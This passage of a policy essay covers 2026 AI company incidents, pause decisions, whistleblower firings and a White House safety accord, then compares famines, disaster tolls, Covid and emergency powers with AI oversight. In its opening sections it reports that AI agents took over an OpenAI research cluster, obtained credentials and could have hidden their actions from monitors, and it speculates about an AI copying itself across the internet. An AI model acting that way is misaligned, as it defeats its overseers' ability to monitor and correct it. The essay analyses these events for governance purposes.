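Outside experts can sometimes inspect a company's systems too, if the company lets them. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production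 safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

### Who decided what to disclose and when to resume

OpenAI disclosed much that embarrassed it. In its August account, it quoted the agents' reasoning and admitted that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response. But it did not choose the timing freely, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI had more freedom with Astra, because no victim was waiting for an explanation. In August it voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

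OpenAI announced its September pause within days. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, anyone relying on the September statement would have believed that OpenAI's most capable models were still idle.

By then the company had used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and had repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This assurance is narrow because it does not rule out a route that would take more effort to exploit, or one that monitors would see but nobody would close in time.

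OpenAI also judged for itself when Astra was safe enough to release. On 1 September it rated the model Critical for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same statement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. When the company tested attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the rest. The decision may have been reasonable, but the same company built the model, set the threshold, ran the tests and stood to earn money from the release.

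Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, complains that the public still does not have the full story of how agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, though OpenAI's technical report outlines what happened, including the accounts the agents created and the credentials they obtained. Wiblin wants Congress to question company staff under oath, including about whether developers have run safety tests whose results were too embarrassing to publish. Companies are unlikely to volunteer an answer, but Congress could ask for one without passing a law that the president might veto.

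### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

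The reasoning agrees with the race model described earlier, in which a team that slows down alone mainly helps its rivals. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies when competitors are close together, which is when each has the strongest reason to cut back on safety. Two evenly matched developers with the same policy would both keep going, even if both wanted to stop. The old promise gave a rival some reason to think Anthropic would stop too.

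Later events show that a company can pause briefly on its own and remain competitive. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it released Astra on 3 September. Anthropic also stopped some of its work for several weeks without falling far behind its competitors. Neither company has tried stopping for a year. Both had just suffered serious failures, so stopping protected their own systems and reputations as well as the public.

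On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI had paused training three days earlier and resumed it eight days after the speech. No one can tell whether a company has kept a promise to slow down unless the promise specifies how speed is measured and how long the slowdown will last.

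Financial pressure may also make long pauses harder. An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until Congress creates a licensing system. It cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that. Public shareholders would expect the company to earn that money back. They could also vote on the company's future, and a large enough majority might be able to weaken the trust.

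Anthropic could still pause under these commitments. It could stop training a new model and use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research. But if it also took existing models off the market, it would be paying for computers that earned no revenue. The article sensibly suggests that the company should disclose whether its contracts allow a safety pause without a penalty.

### What staff can do

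AI company staff have also called for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter cannot bind their employers, but staff can force a company to change course by threatening to resign. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used this threat to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive in less than a week. They were defending a popular leader and the value of their own shares. Employees who demanded a long pause would be asking colleagues to risk the value of their shares, so fewer might sign, and fewer still might be prepared to resign.

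One person can still have an effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. His resignation did not stop Anthropic's work, but Wiblin thinks that it and the Hugging Face attack did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI.

Staff who warn outsiders without first resigning risk being fired. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules, but did not identify the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers exposed a danger or a legitimate secret. Developers need to keep some things secret, including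 weaknesses that attackers could use. But if the company alone decides which disclosures are legitimate, an employee who notices that it has missed a warning sign may say nothing. A public body that could receive such reports in confidence would protect both the secret and the employee.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies made a joint promise to the government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Others, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

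The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them. An independent board committee must receive the reports and make sure the company corrects any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

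Until that happens, no court can enforce the accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Because the accord includes training, it could apply to failures like the July attack, which rules for products on sale would not cover. But the companies still choose their own auditors, so the conflict of interest described earlier remains.

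The accord initially had no public timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced several dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also have announced a process for introducing internal controls.
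- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) also reports the deadlines for the auditors and committees. Public dates make the promise easier to check, since journalists can ask each company in January to name its auditor. It is harder for them to check whether the auditor saw the right records or the committee asked difficult questions. A company that misses the last deadline could also use the word "aim" as an excuse.

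The accord would change each company differently. OpenAI already has a committee that can delay releases, so the outside audit may matter more there. Meta's committee could expose a problem that Zuckerberg would otherwise have kept private, but he could replace its members if he disliked their advice. If an auditor told any of these committees that a model was dangerous, the accord would require the committee to make sure the company dealt with the problem, but it would not require the company to switch the model off in the meantime.

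## How governments have handled disasters and emergency powers

The White House accord relies on staff to report dangers to a committee that will deal with them. Governments have long depended on such reports, and some have punished the people who made them. Past famines, earthquakes and epidemics give some evidence of whether a strong central government protects people better in a disaster. Past states of emergency give some evidence of whether leaders hand back the extra powers they take.

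### Famine and bad news

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines kill the poor, not the people in office, so a ruler who faces no election has little to lose by letting one continue. An elected government has to answer to voters and opposition parties, and newspapers report where people are going hungry. A well-known remedy is to pay people who have lost their incomes to work on public projects, so that they can afford food. Sen's examples include India in 1973 and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, all poor countries that fed their people through natural disasters.

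Sen mainly contrasts democratic India with China, where famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country quickly and merge its farms into communes. In his *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture* (1997), Sen put the deaths at between 23 and 30 million. The higher figure is about ten times the toll of the 1943 famine in British India, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The government's policies killed millions of people a year, but it kept them for three years, and no opposition party or independent newspaper could challenge them.

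During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain from the villages as if the reports were true. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. Mao, the one person who could change the policy, had therefore heard the bad news. A free press would have helped to spread it, but somebody also needed the power to overrule or remove him.

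Critics have looked for counterexamples to Sen's claim that no substantial famine has occurred in a democracy with a free press. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) tests the claim against the food crisis of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, when India had both elections and a free press. Scholars disagree about how many people died, and so about whether this was a "substantial" famine, but every estimate is far below the death toll of China's famine.

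The word "democratic" raises a similar problem. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) treated Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe as a test of Sen's theory. Zimbabwe's newspapers faced harassment and censorship but would still have reported a famine, and according to the post, Mugabe could not stay in office against the voters' wishes. In 2008 he came second in the first round of a presidential election, and violence against his opponents kept him in power. A famine under his rule would therefore not have clearly refuted Sen. But no famine could refute the theory if people may decide afterwards which countries were democratic enough to count.

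Another criticism is that democracies can tolerate deaths that don't make headlines. Life expectancy rose much more in China than in India, and China's had reached nearly 70 years before its reforms of 1979. Sen himself made this point with the economist Jean Drèze, calculating in 1989 that India's higher ordinary death rate led to more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had. Elections and newspapers seem to work best against sudden, visible disasters that the government knows how to stop.

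### Deaths in natural disasters

Famines depend heavily on policy, so it is hard to separate a government's response from its part in causing the disaster. This is less of a problem with earthquakes, which governments do not choose. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Matthew Kahn (2005) compared annual deaths from disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002, looking at the effects of income, geography and institutions. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

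*Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) summarises other research that found fewer casualties in countries with higher incomes, less inequality, less corruption and more democratic governments. These advantages tend to go together, so comparisons between countries cannot fully separate their effects. For example, honest building inspectors may save more people than elections do, but countries that have one usually have the other. If autocracies hide deaths more often than democracies do, democracies' true advantage is larger than the records suggest.

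In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examine whether a constitution that gives the executive more emergency powers saves lives. They give each constitution two scores. The first measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must consent and which events qualify. The second measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

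The study, which covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater powers. This held after allowing for the number of people each disaster affected and for differences such as income, population and type of government. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no consistent effect on deaths.

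Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use emergency powers for purposes other than rescue. In an extreme case, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic declared martial law after a hurricane, imposed emergency taxes on all citizens, and used the disaster to establish a dictatorship that lasted for decades. During Covid, Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia suspended parliamentary sittings, and Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations, although these steps would not by themselves have cured or isolated people.

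Misuse of emergency powers does not explain all the results. The death toll was linked to the text of the constitution whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If misuse were causing the deaths, one would expect a clearer difference when the powers were in force. Countries also do not acquire their constitutions at random, even though earthquakes strike more or less at random. Those that give the executive sweeping powers may also have weak local government or a distrustful public, and either could lead to more deaths in a flood. The study is stronger evidence that sweeping powers do not reliably save lives than that they cause deaths.

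### China and Covid

Covid is the hardest test of these ideas because China's government handled some parts of the epidemic very badly and others very well. At the end of December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness. On 3 January the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. China had concealed SARS in 2003, and local officials again had good reason to fear reporting bad news.

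Once China's national leaders accepted the danger of Covid-19, they acted on a scale few other governments could have matched. On 23 January 2020 they sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. By spring they had almost stopped the virus from spreading within China, and for most of the next two years people there had fewer infections, and often fewer restrictions, than people in Europe or the Americas.

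China's strict Covid controls became much more burdensome as the virus grew more contagious. In 2022 the government confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of its controls. It had spent heavily on testing and quarantine, but only about 40 per cent of people over 80, who were among those most at risk, had received a booster dose. Winter had begun, and hospitals had little time to prepare.

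China's government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks after it ended containment. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the first two months. Their estimate, based on obituaries from three universities and on internet searches, ranges from 0.71 to 4.43 million. The central figure is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people in China, while the United States had by then officially recorded about 330 Covid deaths per 100,000. China's containment therefore probably saved a great many lives despite the badly prepared exit, unless the true toll was near the top of the range.

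New Zealand shows that a democracy could also contain the virus, and reopen more safely. It closed its borders, kept infections very low, and vaccinated more than 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over before letting the virus spread in 2022. Its success proves little about what India or the United States could have done, because it is a remote island country of about five million people. But it enforced strict rules without silencing its doctors, and the government knew voters would judge the reopening at an election.

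### Why official death counts mislead

A country that tests few people for Covid will record few Covid deaths. Governments also defined a Covid death differently. In December 2022, for example, China counted only patients who died of pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus. Counting excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier years would predict, avoids both problems because the recorded cause of death does not matter.

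The gap between official Covid deaths and excess deaths is large enough to reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose a democracy has 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people and attributes 180 of them to Covid, while an autocracy has 240 and attributes 60. The autocracy's official death rate is a third of the democracy's, but its excess death rate is a fifth higher.

The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million Covid deaths. Its estimate was more than three times the official count for Russia, but about ten times the official count for India, which has elections and many independent newspapers. The Indian government rejected the estimate. Poor death records can hide a disaster even where people are free to write about it.

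Excess deaths reflect more than deaths from the virus. They include people who died because hospitals were full, and they are lower if a lockdown prevented other deaths, such as those from road accidents. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so researchers have to fill the gaps with models. The choice of period also affects comparisons, since one that ends in 2021 includes the benefits of China's containment policy but not the deaths that followed when China ended it.

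Democracies had very different results in the COVID-19 pandemic. Peru and Bulgaria had some of the highest excess death rates in the world in 2020 and 2021, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal. In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz) cited Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies that had contained the virus well. Germany had a far worse second wave the following winter, so early success was not a reliable guide to later results. Seraphine Maerz and other researchers also found no evidence in 2020 that governments saved lives by violating democratic standards, but reliable excess-death figures did not yet exist for most of the world.

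Some autocratic governments contained Covid effectively, and elections alone did not protect people from it. China's record suggests that centralised command creates a risk that subordinates will hide a threat at the start and that leaders will keep a policy long after its harms have changed.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over Covid. Lührmann and colleagues warned that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, but judged that another 47 had responded without endangering democracy. Because these were forecasts made within weeks of most of the declarations, evidence about what usually happens has to come from earlier emergencies.

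*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), later published in *Comparative Politics*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney identified periods of decline using ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of specialists to judge countries' elections, courts and freedoms. They compared these periods with records of declared emergencies. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they describe 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown and say they allowed for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

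The 75 per cent increase is relative. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of beginning to erode in a given year, its chance during an emergency would be 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years and put the increase at 59 per cent. Of the declines that coincided with an emergency, 86 per cent ended in the collapse of democracy.

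The earlier paper compares an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a disease and may also make the patient worse. A coup attempt or an economic collapse can both damage democracy and lead a government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already intend to dismantle democracy may also declare more emergencies.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one democracy in ten has such a leader. These dangerous leaders govern under an emergency in 30 per cent of years, and other leaders do so in 10 per cent. Democracy begins to erode in 8 per cent of years under dangerous leaders and 1 per cent under others, whether or not there is an emergency. Erosion would then begin in about 2.8 per cent of emergency years and 1.6 per cent of other years. An observer who could not identify the dangerous leaders would find erosion about 75 per cent more likely during emergencies,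 even though emergencies caused none of it.

Controlling for wealth and inequality would not remove this problem, because neither measures a leader's intentions. The real effect is probably smaller than 75 per cent, but individual cases strongly suggest that it is not zero. The table includes three countries from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, along with an earlier emergency in India and one in an American state.

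| Emergency | What the government did | What happened to the powers |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1975–77 | Jailed opponents, censored newspapers and limited the courts' power to review emergencies | The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, called an election and lost; parliament later restored the courts' power |
| Turkey, 2016–18 | Jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 after a failed coup | The emergency ended, but a new constitution let the president keep ruling by decree |
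| Hungary, from 2015 | Declared emergencies over migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine | One emergency followed or overlapped another for years |
| Michigan, 2020 | The governor extended a Covid emergency without the legislature's approval | The state's supreme court struck down the law she had used |
| South Korea, 2024 | The president banned political activity and sent soldiers to parliament | Parliament rejected martial law within hours, and the president later lost his office |

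Turkey is the clearest example of emergency powers doing damage that might not otherwise have occurred. The government held the vote on its new constitution during the emergency, while it was closing media outlets and arresting critics. The new constitution made the president's powers permanent, so he no longer needed the emergency by the time it formally ended. Someone who checked only whether Turkey lifted the emergency on time would miss this change.

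The Israel Democracy Institute chose to study five formerly stable democracies that had already declined substantially, so its study can show how emergencies contributed to decline but not how often they lead to it. The institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that leaders can dismantle democracy without declaring one. In 2000, for example, Venezuela's parliament passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez issue 49 decrees, so a rule that restricted only declared emergencies would not have stopped him.

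### Unlawful emergencies and the American response

Some governments break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. In a smaller group of 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

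The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible explanation is that these countries had stricter rules to break. Whatever the reason, a good legal tradition did not ensure that governments obeyed the law. The risk was also higher where emergency provisions were more permissive, so giving the executive more latitude did not ensure that it obeyed the law either.

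Several American states limited governors' emergency powers after seeing how governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states also passed limits. The Cato Institute complains that states waited to make these reforms until governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than necessary.

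The democratic system also corrected itself, as judges, legislators and voters each took power away from state governors, who accepted the result. This took months or longer, which was soon enough to prevent a permanent emergency but too late for businesses that mistaken orders had already closed. Limits on emergency powers still differ greatly between states. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Dealing with Disaster* finds that, among state constitutions, Texas's has the most limited emergency provisions and Georgia's the most expansive.

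### How much of this applies to AI

People's reluctance to report bad news is the part of this record that applies most directly to AI. Companies that build AI are usually hierarchies, and an engineer who finds a serious flaw just before a release may face some of the same pressures as a doctor in Wuhan. China's experience also suggests that reporting channels are not enough. Peng reported the famine to Mao and lost his post. Similarly, a safety team that can warn only the chief executive can do little if the chief executive does not want to listen.

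Sen's argument about elections is harder to apply to AI. People know when they are hungry and governments know how to relieve hunger, but a dangerous AI system may show no sign of trouble, and nobody may know how to fix it. Voters and journalists would have little to act on until an incident occurred or an insider spoke out. A gradual loss of human control might resemble India's chronic malnutrition more than a famine, because no single day would be bad enough to bring down a government.

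All these disasters left survivors who could learn from them. The Chinese famine killed less than 5 per cent of the country's people and about one per cent of the world's. India could compare its own policies with China's, New Zealand could watch the first wave of Covid abroad before the virus spread widely at home, and American states could rewrite their laws for the next epidemic. Democracies' better record in natural disasters may partly reflect this kind of learning, since storms and earthquakes recur and voters can punish a government that was unprepared. That advantage would matter much less in an existential catastrophe, because nobody could try again afterwards.

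The time available to respond is another difference. Mao's government had three years to change its policy, and the early silence in Wuhan lasted only weeks in an epidemic that went on for years. Officials might have only a few hours to respond to an AI system that copied itself across the internet. China's speed after 23 January 2020 is a fair argument for letting someone act at once in such a case, but the weeks lost before then are an equally good argument against relying on one chain of command to notice the danger.

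The record of emergency powers may be too reassuring, because it comes from governments that relied on people who could refuse to cooperate. In South Korea, soldiers had orders to seize parliament, but some hesitated while crowds gathered and parliamentary staff helped to hold them off. That delay gave 190 legislators time to meet and vote against martial law. If obedient AI systems had been sent instead of soldiers, the legislators might never have reached the chamber. Every government in Lührmann and Rooney's study also needed police, soldiers and officials who could have refused.
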